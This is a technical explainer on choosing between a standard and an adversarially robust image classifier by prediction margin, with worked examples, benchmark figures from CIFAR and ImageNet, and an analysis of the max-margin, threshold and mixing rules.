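# Choosing Between Two Classifiers by Prediction Margin, and What Adversarial Perturbations Do to the Choice

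## Adversarial perturbations and the reason for keeping two classifiers

Choosing between two classifiers by prediction margin is a machine learning technique for getting one answer from two models that disagree. In the best-studied case, one image classifier is accurate on ordinary pictures but easy to attack, while the other resists attack but makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Both models process every picture. When their answers differ, the system uses the models' margins to choose one. A model's margin is the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. The technique comes from research on adversarial robustness, the study of how classifiers behave when someone deliberately alters their inputs.

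### From scores to probabilities

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, which for a picture is a long list of pixel values, and computes K numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. The prediction is the class with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

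p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox gives a picture the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. Adding 10 to every logit would not change these probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 changes the probabilities to 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, but the prediction is still cat. Two classifiers can therefore predict the same class for every input and still give very different probabilities.

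### What an attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier get it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, then for a given distance measure and attack radius ε, an adversarial sample is any valid input within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a class other than c.

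The radius means little without the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Computers usually store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker may move all the values at once, each up or down, and a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Another common choice is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change, often with a radius of 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times that radius.

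The threat model, the statement of what an attacker can do, covers the attacker's knowledge of the network as well as the norm and radius. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each logit responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct class, and calculates its gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker then moves every value one fixed step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the range, so every robustness figure below may be too high.

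### Training against attacks, and testing the result

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training pictures with an attack such as PGD and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed versions correctly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known variant called TRADES. Its loss has one term for classifying the original picture correctly and another that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original and on its worst nearby perturbation. A tuning constant sets the balance between the two terms.

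Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the radius. Better attacks can only lower robust accuracy, so a published figure is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

Developers have often set that limit too high. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. One cause was the loss most attackers used, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability and goes flat when that probability is close to 1. For one model, almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD had no useful direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant,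 which leaves every prediction unchanged, gave a much more accurate measure of how weak the model was.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model:

- APGD-CE runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that starts at twice the attack radius and halves when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
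- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches another class, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, the black-box member, tries random changes to square patches of the picture, with a budget of 5,000 queries.

The difference of logits ratio fixes the scaling problem. In its basic form, it is the negative of the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture, that is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Doubling the logits gives −(8 − 4)/(8 − 2), which is also −0.67.

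AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. Some researchers now use only part of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB, one of its attacks, on the grounds that it is much less effective than the others. Croce and Hein proposed the suite only as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses it the same way. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. Its tables list the AutoAttack accuracy alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

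### The price of robustness

CIFAR-100 is a standard test set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists two networks for it whose accuracies show why it can help to keep two classifiers. On clean images, a standard ResNet-152 has an accuracy of 91.38%, and an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 has an accuracy of 75.22%. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the ResNet's accuracy falls to 0.00% and the WideResNet's to 42.67%.

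In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper, robust error, the share of inputs that a model gets wrong under attack, is the sum of ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. For the ResNet, ordinary error is 8.62% and boundary error is 91.38%, so an attacker can make it misclassify every picture that it otherwise gets right. For the WideResNet, the figures are 24.78% and 32.55%. Adversarial training has cut the boundary error by almost two thirds and nearly tripled the ordinary error.

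The comparison is not quite fair, because the ResNet had a large extra training set. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, tried to isolate the loss of accuracy due to robustness by comparing each of 184 robust models with an ordinary model, which had the same architecture in 90 cases and a closely related one in the other 94. For the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match, the robust version was on average 13.96 points less accurate on clean pictures. The average over all 38 CIFAR-100 models is 17.47 points, but it relies on stand-in architectures. For the most robust model under AutoAttack, the stand-in's accuracy works out at 95.34%, which is Bunzel's figure for that architecture on the much easier CIFAR-10, so the smaller average looks safer. On that basis, most of the 16-point gap between the two networks is probably due to robustness.

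It is less clear why making a classifier more robust should reduce its accuracy at all. Zhang and colleagues built a toy case in which this trade-off is unavoidable. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so an attacker can flip every prediction and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is only 50%.

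Photographs do not have that striped structure. People can still name the object in a picture after a change of 8/255, which suggests that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust at that radius. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) derive an explicit curve for how fast adversarial error can shrink when a classifier may exceed the lowest possible ordinary error by only a set amount. For some attack strengths, a classifier cannot achieve the best rate on both ordinary and attacked inputs. These are worst-case results over a broad family of data distributions, so they do not establish how many percentage points of ordinary accuracy a classifier must lose on CIFAR-100 to be robust.

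### Single robust models in 2026

The trade-off has narrowed unevenly. The table compares the leading single robust models with the standard models that Bai and colleagues used. The standard models all score 0.00% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the robust ImageNet figures come from Bunzel. ImageNet is a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual radius is 4/255.

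| Test set | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard model's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 98.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 91.38% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 86.18% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been large. In the same table, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader, which trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, is almost 30 points more robust and also more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 still ranks first on RobustBench, and a later attack lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The lack of change is partly due to the leaderboard itself, since Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

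The 62.12% on ImageNet needs some caution because it comes from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse is an operator that developers insert into an already robust network to suppress small variations in its internal features. On both CIFAR sets it seemed to set a record under AutoAttack, with 75.28% and 44.78%. A stronger attack, which replaces the operator's gradient with a usable approximation, then lowered those figures to 73.10% and 42.25%, slightly below the same networks without MeanSparse. On the other hand, the leaderboard may understate what a single model can do on ImageNet, because nearly all its ImageNet entries use no additional training data. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports beating the previous ImageNet record for ℓ∞ robustness by 11.4% with adversarial training on a web-scale collection of images.

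A developer who has to pick one model still faces a difficult choice, especially on CIFAR-100. If attackers tamper with fewer than about 27% of the inputs, the standard ResNet gets more answers right overall than the robust WideResNet, even though it gets every attacked input wrong. Bai and colleagues observe that companies rarely deploy robust models, which they attribute to the loss of clean accuracy. They also point out that adversarial training from scratch takes a great deal of computation and is hard to apply to existing large models. Keeping both networks as they are and combining their outputs avoids the retraining but requires running two networks for every picture.

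If we knew which inputs were attacked, we could send those to the WideResNet and the rest to the ResNet, for 91.38% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy. Choosing between the two models at random would give 83.3% accuracy on clean images and could drop to 21.3% under attack. But we don't know at prediction time whether an input was attacked. The perturbation is too small to see, and we can't check the answer against the correct label because that label is what we need to predict. The choice of model therefore has to depend on something we can measure from the image and the two sets of logits, usually the margin.

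## What the margin measures, and what it does not

Computing a margin takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already produced the scores. But researchers use "margin" for several quantities, which can rank the same pictures differently. The size of a margin also depends on the scale of the logits, which may be unrelated to how reliable the classifier is.

### Three margins

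Write z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ for a classifier's highest and second-highest logits on some input, and p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ for the corresponding probabilities. Then:

logit margin = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

probability margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

The cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a logit margin of 2 and a probability margin of 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.73. A logit margin has no upper limit, while a probability margin can't exceed 1. Bai and colleagues call the probability margin the confidence margin. People also use it outside image classification. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), for example, uses it to choose which multiple-choice questions a small language model should pass to a larger one, starting with those that have the smallest margin.

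Neither of these margins can be negative, because both compare the winner with the runner-up, whichever classes those are. The signed margin instead follows one fixed class k:

signed margin of class k = z_k − (highest logit among the other classes)

For the cat picture, the signed margin is 2 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for fox. If an attacker changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the logit margin becomes 0.5 in favour of dog, which on its own looks like an ordinary, slightly uncertain answer. The signed margin for cat drops from 2 to −0.5, which shows that the attack worked. A developer testing a model knows the correct class and can track its signed margin, but a deployed system can use only the unsigned versions.

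### Two classes and many classes

The logit margin has a simple meaning in terms of probabilities. Both p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

p₍₁₎ / p₍₂₎ = exp(z₍₁₎) / exp(z₍₂₎) = exp(z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎)

The logit margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities. A margin of 2 means that the classifier gives cat about 7.4 times the probability it gives dog. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the margin unchanged. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, uses this property to explain why the gap between the top two candidates can be a better guide than the top score, which varies from case to case.

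With only two classes, the two probabilities add up to 1. If m is the logit margin, then p₍₁₎ = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the probability margin is

p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ = (1 − e^(−m)) / (1 + e^(−m)) = tanh(m/2)

Since tanh always rises with m, the two margins put inputs in the same order. With two classes, the maximum probability, p₍₁₎, and the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which are two other common confidence scores, also give this order. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. For two classes with probability margin δ, *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates the entropy as log 2 − δ²/2. This is close at δ = 0.5 (0.568, against a true value of 0.562) but poor near δ = 1, where it gives 0.19 instead of 0. The exact entropy falls steadily as the margin grows, so ranking by lowest entropy gives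 the same order as ranking by largest margin.

With more classes, the relationship becomes

p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ = (p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎) · tanh(m/2)

Unlike the logit margin, the probability margin also depends on the total probability of the top two classes. Suppose the top two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30 for one picture, and 0.20 and 0.02 for another. The probability margins are 0.30 and 0.18, so the first picture ranks higher. The logit margins are log 2 = 0.69 and log 10 = 2.30, so the second ranks higher. The second picture's probabilities require at least 41 classes, because the remaining 0.78 must be split among classes with at most 0.02 each, so they are possible on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

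### Maximum probability and entropy

The scores can also disagree with only three classes, as these two made-up pictures show:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Probability margin | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 0.53 |

Maximum probability and entropy both favour A, and both margins favour B. If the probabilities are accurate, the answer for A is right 50% of the time and the answer for B 46%. But a tiny change in the logits is enough to flip the answer for A, and flipping the answer for B would take a much larger one.

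In theory, maximum probability is the best score for spotting errors when the network's probabilities are exactly right, a classical result that Cattelan and Silva (2023) cite in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) show that the logit margin is also optimal if, in addition, all the classes below the top two combined have much less probability than the runner-up. This fits the formula above, since the extra factor is then close to 1.

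In practice the logit margin often does better than maximum probability. Heng and Soh ranked each model's predictions by confidence, accepted them in that order, and averaged the error rate over every possible share of accepted predictions. For EVA, a strong ImageNet classifier, the average was 3.32% with maximum probability and 2.33% with the logit margin. For a version of CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, the averages were 9.08% and 4.83%. For a language model classifying Amazon reviews, maximum probability did slightly better, with 12.2% against 12.4%.

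In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) recommend either maximum probability or the margin for spotting errors on clean data. They tested a more compute-intensive alternative that checks how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image, such as blurring or a slight rotation. On average, it was worse than maximum probability at spotting errors in every model family they tested, and in one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

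Cattelan and Silva offer a plausible reason for these mixed results. They measured how well confidence scores rank the predictions of 84 ImageNet classifiers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, maximum probability scored 0.440, the probability margin 0.382 and the logit margin 0.194. For the older VGG16, the order was reversed, at 0.184, 0.190 and 0.205. Some networks seem to spread too much probability over classes that are effectively ruled out. Cattelan and Silva suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to put a little probability on every wrong class. The logit margin ignores that leftover probability, which helps if it is an artefact of training but hurts if it reflects real uncertainty. So for the picture with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, we can't tell whether to trust the logit margin of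 2.30 without knowing how the network performs on labelled data.

Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a score computed from the logits, as all of these are, can't detect a change in the network's internal features that leaves the logits unchanged. Maximum probability misses even more because it is a single number. In a network with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions have no first-order effect on it. The same argument applies to a margin, which is also a single number. When Shin and Kim added a measure of how unusual a picture's features were for the predicted class, error detection improved or stayed the same in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data.

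A large margin can also come from the background of an image rather than its subject. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested a CLIP model on photographs of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the margin. They also set a threshold meant to accept about 80% of the model's answers. When they used the margin as the score, the combination of bird and background accepted least often had an acceptance rate 13.3 percentage points below the overall rate, compared with 4.2 points when they used the highest logit. But using the highest logit raised the error rate among accepted answers by 2.3 points.

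### The scale problem

Most of this evidence is about ranking a single model's predictions against each other. Choosing between two models requires comparing margins from different networks, and those margins may not be on the same scale.

Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant multiplies every logit margin by that constant but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Suppose the standard model predicts "dog" with a logit margin of 3 and the robust model predicts "cat" with a margin of 2. A system that chooses the prediction with the larger margin picks dog. If we double the robust model's logits, its margin becomes 4 and the system picks cat, although neither model has become more accurate or robust. Probability margins have the same problem, though they can't exceed 1. For the original cat picture, doubling the logits raises the probability margin from 0.73 to 0.96.

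Real networks scale their logits differently. The CLIP models that Sahoo and colleagues tested compute a similarity between picture and text and multiply it by 100 to get a logit. SigLIP, a similar model, multiplies by 117.3 and then subtracts 12.9. The subtraction cancels in the margin, but the multiplier still affects it, so a gap of 0.02 in similarity gives a logit margin of 2.00 in CLIP and 2.35 in SigLIP.

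Rescaling a model's logits doesn't change how the logit margin ranks inputs, which *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) counts among the margin's advantages over softmax-based scores. Kalita and Singh write that rescaling doesn't change the ranking by maximum probability either, but that is only guaranteed with two classes. Doubling the logits for pictures A and B changes their maximum probabilities to 0.52 and 0.59, so B now ranks first.

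### Putting two models on the same scale

The most common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Developers usually choose T on held-out labelled data so that the probabilities match the network's accuracy as closely as possible. For example, about 80% of the answers given with a probability of 0.8 should be right. Choosing T separately for each of two networks gives their maximum probabilities roughly the same meaning, so a comparison no longer depends on the arbitrary scale of the logits.

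This works only when the inputs resemble the data used to choose T. Cattelan and Silva cite earlier findings that changes in the data can make probabilities less accurate, especially after temperature scaling. An attacker changes the data on purpose, so a temperature chosen on clean pictures is not guaranteed to work on attacked ones.

The best temperature also depends on what we want it for. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing T to make the probabilities accurate improved the ranking score for maximum probability from 0.440 to 0.351. Choosing T to get the best ranking improved it to 0.196, almost the same as the logit margin's 0.194. To see why, rewrite the maximum probability as

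1/p₍₁₎ − 1 = Σ exp(−(z₍₁₎ − z_j)/T)

where the sum covers every class j except the winner. As T falls, the lower-ranked classes shrink fastest and the runner-up's term comes to dominate. Maximum probability then ranks inputs almost exactly as the logit margin does.

At the limit of T = 0, the top class gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets 0. Bai and colleagues use this setting for their standard model, partly because its wrong answers under attack often have probability margins close to 1 anyway. Every answer from the standard model then has a margin of exactly 1, so only the robust model's margin can vary. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, with clean accuracy held at 82.8%, lowering T from 1 to 0 raised the combined system's robust accuracy from 41.3% to 41.6%, a difference of three pictures.

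An earlier remedy came from RobBoost, a method for combining models that Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) introduced in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*. For each picture and each wrong class, it calculates a lower limit on the margin within an attack radius ε:

guaranteed margin = b − ε·s

Here b is roughly the margin before any attack, and s measures how sensitive the margin is to changes in the picture. If one model has b = 2 and s = 50, and another has b = 10 and s = 400, their guaranteed margins at ε = 0.02 are 1 and 2. The second model's margin is larger, but its guarantee holds only up to a radius of b/s = 0.025, while the first model's holds up to 0.04.

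Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh say that this ratio of b to s matters most for robustness. RobBoost divides each model's outputs by that model's average b over all pictures and wrong classes, rather than by s. If the averages here are 2 and 10, the guaranteed margins become 0.5 and 0.2, and the first model correctly scores higher. The method uses one constant per model, so it doesn't change how either model ranks its own predictions.

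Standardising the logits, by contrast, uses a different constant for every picture. It subtracts the mean of the picture's logits and divides by their standard deviation, so any constant that multiplies all the logits cancels. Bai and colleagues do this to the robust model before reshaping its logits further with a nonlinear function. They give two examples, both with a logit margin of 0.1:

| | (0.9, 1, 1.1) | (−2, 1, 1.1) |
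|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.033 |
| Standard deviation | 0.082 | 1.438 |
| Standardised logits | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.41, 0.67, 0.74) |
| Logit margin before | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logit margin after | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| Probability margin before | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Probability margin after | 0.51 | 0.03 |

In the second example, the network scores one class far below the other two, which are nearly tied. Bai and colleagues suggest that such near-ties are more common when the network is wrong. If so, shrinking the margin in these cases helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. They report a slight improvement from standardising alone.

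Standardising removes the arbitrary scale of a model's logits, but it also removes any real difference in confidence that shows up as their overall spread. In the first example, the original probabilities were nearly equal (0.30, 0.33 and 0.37), but after standardising, the top class has a probability of 0.72. The logits (9, 10, 11) give the same standardised values, even though their top probability was already 0.67 before standardising.

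On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation from only the top 250 of the 1,000 classes, because the rest barely affect the prediction but considerably affect those statistics. Cattelan and Silva tested a more flexible version, which centres the logits, divides them by an adjustable measure of their overall size, and uses the highest result as the confidence score. It improved EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking score to 0.169, but VGG16's was 0.202, worse than with plain maximum probability. This suggests that developers should check any such adjustment on labelled data for each model.

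### Margin and distance to the boundary

A large margin seems to suggest that an attacker would have to change the picture a lot to change the answer. But the margin is a gap between scores, and the attacker works on pixels. The quantity that directly measures vulnerability is the distance to the decision boundary, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different prediction from x

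Multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change the distance from an input to the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) explains that computing this distance exactly is intractable for deep networks. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, since a smaller perturbation might also have worked.

The margin is closely related to distance in the network's last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of internal features, with weights w_k for class k, plus a constant. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance from the picture's features to the boundary between classes i and j is (z_i − z_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖. If the weight vectors of all the classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary. But this is a distance in feature space. The earlier layers can stretch or compress the distances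 between pictures, so a tiny change in the pixels can become a large change in the features.

The Lipschitz constant L puts a limit on this stretching. A network is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where f gives the vector of logits. Under the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ can then change the logit vector by at most L‖δ‖. To change the answer, it has to close the gap m between the winner and some other class. It does this most efficiently by lowering one logit and raising the other by equal amounts, which closes the gap by √2 times the length of the change. The answer therefore can't change unless √2·L‖δ‖ is at least m. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, state the general version:

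d(x) ≥ m(x)/(cL), with c = 2^((p−1)/p)

The constant c is √2 for the ℓ2 norm and 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, and L must be measured in the same norm. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a logit margin above 0.71 guarantees the prediction when L = 1, but the margin would have to be above 71 when L = 100. Doubling the logits doubles both m and L, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the guaranteed distance.

A useful value of L is hard to find. Some networks have a small L by design, but this lowers their clean accuracy. For standard pretrained networks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the known limits on L as vacuous, meaning too large to give a useful guarantee. Without such a guarantee, a picture with a large margin may still be close to the boundary. For example, the standard ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100 has zero robust accuracy, so every picture that it originally gets right is within 8/255 of the boundary,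 whatever the margin.

Even a good value of L doesn't guarantee that the picture with the larger margin is farther from the boundary. Suppose cL = 1, one picture has a margin of 0.9 and is at distance 1 from the boundary, and another has a margin of 0.5 and is at distance 3. Both satisfy the inequality, but the picture with the larger margin is easier to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if ranking pictures by margin always gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the boundary. Most of the adversarially trained networks they tested were roughly margin-consistent.

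## Three rules for choosing between two classifiers

Every rule in this section uses two sets of class probabilities for one picture. The standard model gives class i probability p_i, and the robust model gives it probability q_i. The standard model predicts class s, and the robust model predicts class r. When s and r are the same, every rule returns that class, so the rules matter only when the two models disagree.

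Six hypothetical pictures of a cat show how the rules behave. An attacker has altered pictures 4 to 6. There are four classes, and all margins are probability margins.

| Picture | Standard model's answer (margin) | Robust model's probabilities for cat, dog, fox, hare | Robust model's answer (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clean | cat (0.97) | 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | cat (0.68) |
| 2, clean | cat (0.95) | 0.38, 0.46, 0.10, 0.06 | dog (0.08) |
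| 3, clean | cat (0.95) | 0.05, 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 | dog (0.05) |
| 4, attacked | dog (0.99) | 0.65, 0.25, 0.06, 0.04 | cat (0.40) |
| 5, attacked | fox (0.99) | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10 | cat (0.05) |
| 6, attacked | dog (0.99) | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10 | cat (0.05) |

For each of the six pictures, at least one model is right, so a perfect rule would get all six right. The standard model alone gets three right, and the robust model alone gets four.

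### The max-margin rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, define a Max-Margin Ensemble for any number of models. It computes each model's probability margin and returns the prediction of the model with the largest one. For two models with margins m_std and m_rob, this becomes

answer = r if m_rob > m_std, and s otherwise

The rule has no parameters to tune. It picks the standard model's answer for all six pictures, and is right on the three clean ones and wrong on the three attacked ones. Picture 4 is the most worrying case, because the robust model has the right answer with a reasonable margin of 0.40, but the rule still picks the standard model's wrong answer, which has a margin of 0.99.

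The attacker only needs to make the standard model wrong by a large margin, even if the robust model is still right. This is easy because nothing in the standard model's training prevents it. Comparing margins symmetrically makes more sense when all the models are about equally hard to attack. Yang and colleagues studied ensembles of this kind, in which every member was trained for robustness, and proved conditions under which such an ensemble resists attack.

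Softening the standard model's probabilities can correct the choice on picture 4, but it can also cause wrong choices on pictures the standard model gets right. If we treat picture 4 as a contest between two classes, a probability margin of 0.99 corresponds to a logit margin of 5.29. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 6.25 lowers the probability margin to 0.40, the same as the robust model's, and a slightly higher temperature gives the right answer. But the same temperature cuts the standard model's margin on picture 2, where it is right, from 0.95 to about 0.29. The rule would then choose any wrong answer from the robust model with a larger margin than that. Such answers are common. In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) found a median margin of 0.378 for the wrong answers of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on clean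 pictures. The attacker can also respond to a higher temperature by pushing the standard model's logits further apart.

Some recent work still relies on a symmetric comparison. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, combine three networks, two with adversarial training and one trained only on clean local data. Each network's weight is proportional to

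m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

where m is its highest class probability. They expect the clean-trained network to become less confident on attacked pictures. If it instead gave a wrong class a probability of 0.995 while the other two gave the right class 0.65, it would get about 68% of the total weight, and the wrong class would win.

This didn't happen in their main tests. The attacker made perturbations using a public encoder, a network that turns pictures into features, and had no access to the clean-trained network. In one set of tests, on photographs of ten kinds of animal, adding the clean-trained network raised clean accuracy from 84.51% to 91.66% and accuracy under attack from 72.47% to 74.71%. The second increase suggests that perturbations transferred from the public encoder often failed to fool the clean-trained network. The tests don't show what would happen if an attacker targeted that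 network directly.

### The threshold rule

If the standard model had the same margin on every picture, the max-margin rule would simply compare the robust model's margin with a constant. The threshold rule does this explicitly, with a constant τ that the developer chooses:

answer = r if m_rob ≥ τ, and s otherwise

The standard model's confidence no longer affects the decision, so a margin of 0.99 on a wrong answer gives the attacker no advantage. With τ = 0.2, the system uses the robust model's answer on pictures 1 and 4 and the standard model's answer on the other four. It gets the three clean pictures and picture 4 right. On pictures 5 and 6 the robust model is right, but its margin of 0.05 is below τ, so the system uses the standard model's wrong answer.

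It matters which model's margin we test. Suppose we kept the standard model's answer whenever its margin reached a threshold, and used the robust model's answer otherwise. Here, the standard model's wrong answers under attack have margins of 0.99, while its right answers on clean pictures have margins of 0.95 to 0.97. Any threshold low enough to keep those right answers would also keep the wrong ones.

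Setting τ = 0 uses only the robust model, and any τ above 1 uses only the standard model. In between, raising τ corrects more of the robust model's mistakes on clean pictures but hands the standard model more attacked pictures that the robust model had classified correctly. A τ of 0.2 may be rather low for clean pictures, since it would hand over fewer than half of the robust model's mistakes if their median margin were the 0.378 that Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi found. But a higher τ makes it easier for an attacker to force a hand-over, because the attacker doesn't have to lower the robust model's margin as much.

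### The mixing rule

Another option is to average the two models' probabilities and return the class with the highest result. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi use the weighted average

score_i = (1 − α)p_i + αq_i

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the robust model. This is the two-model case of what Yang and colleagues call a Weighted Ensemble. In practice the system outputs the logarithm of each score. That doesn't change the order of the classes, but it gives standard attacks the logits they expect, so that a developer can test the mixture properly.

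The mixture can predict a class that neither model predicts, so this isn't always a choice between two answers. Suppose that α = 5/6 (about 0.833), the standard model gives cat 0.50, dog 0.48 and fox 0.02, and the robust model gives cat 0.15, dog 0.39, fox 0.40 and hare 0.06. The standard model predicts cat and the robust model predicts fox. The mixture's scores are 0.21 for cat, 0.41 for dog and 0.34 for fox, so it predicts dog.

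This can't happen if the standard model's output is one-hot, with all the probability on its predicted class, as it is at the temperature of 0 that Bai and colleagues use in *MixedNUTS*. The scores are then

score_s = (1 − α) + αq_s

score_i = αq_i for every other class i

Among the classes other than s, the robust model's own choice r has the highest score, so only r or s can win. The robust model wins when αq_r > (1 − α) + αq_s. Subtracting αq_s from both sides and dividing by α gives

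q_r − q_s > (1 − α)/α

So whenever the two models disagree, the robust model's answer wins if its probability for its own class exceeds its probability for the standard model's class by more than (1 − α)/α. Otherwise, the standard model's answer wins. With α = 5/6, the required gap is 0.2. On picture 2, the robust model gives dog 0.46 and cat 0.38, a gap of only 0.08, so the standard model's answer wins. On picture 4, the gap is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, so the robust model's answer wins.

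### The pairwise gap

This resembles the threshold rule with τ = (1 − α)/α, but the two rules use different gaps. The threshold rule uses the gap between the robust model's top class and its runner-up, while the mixing rule uses the gap between that top class and the class the standard model chose. The two gaps are equal if the standard model chose the runner-up or a class tied with it. Otherwise, the mixing rule's gap is larger.

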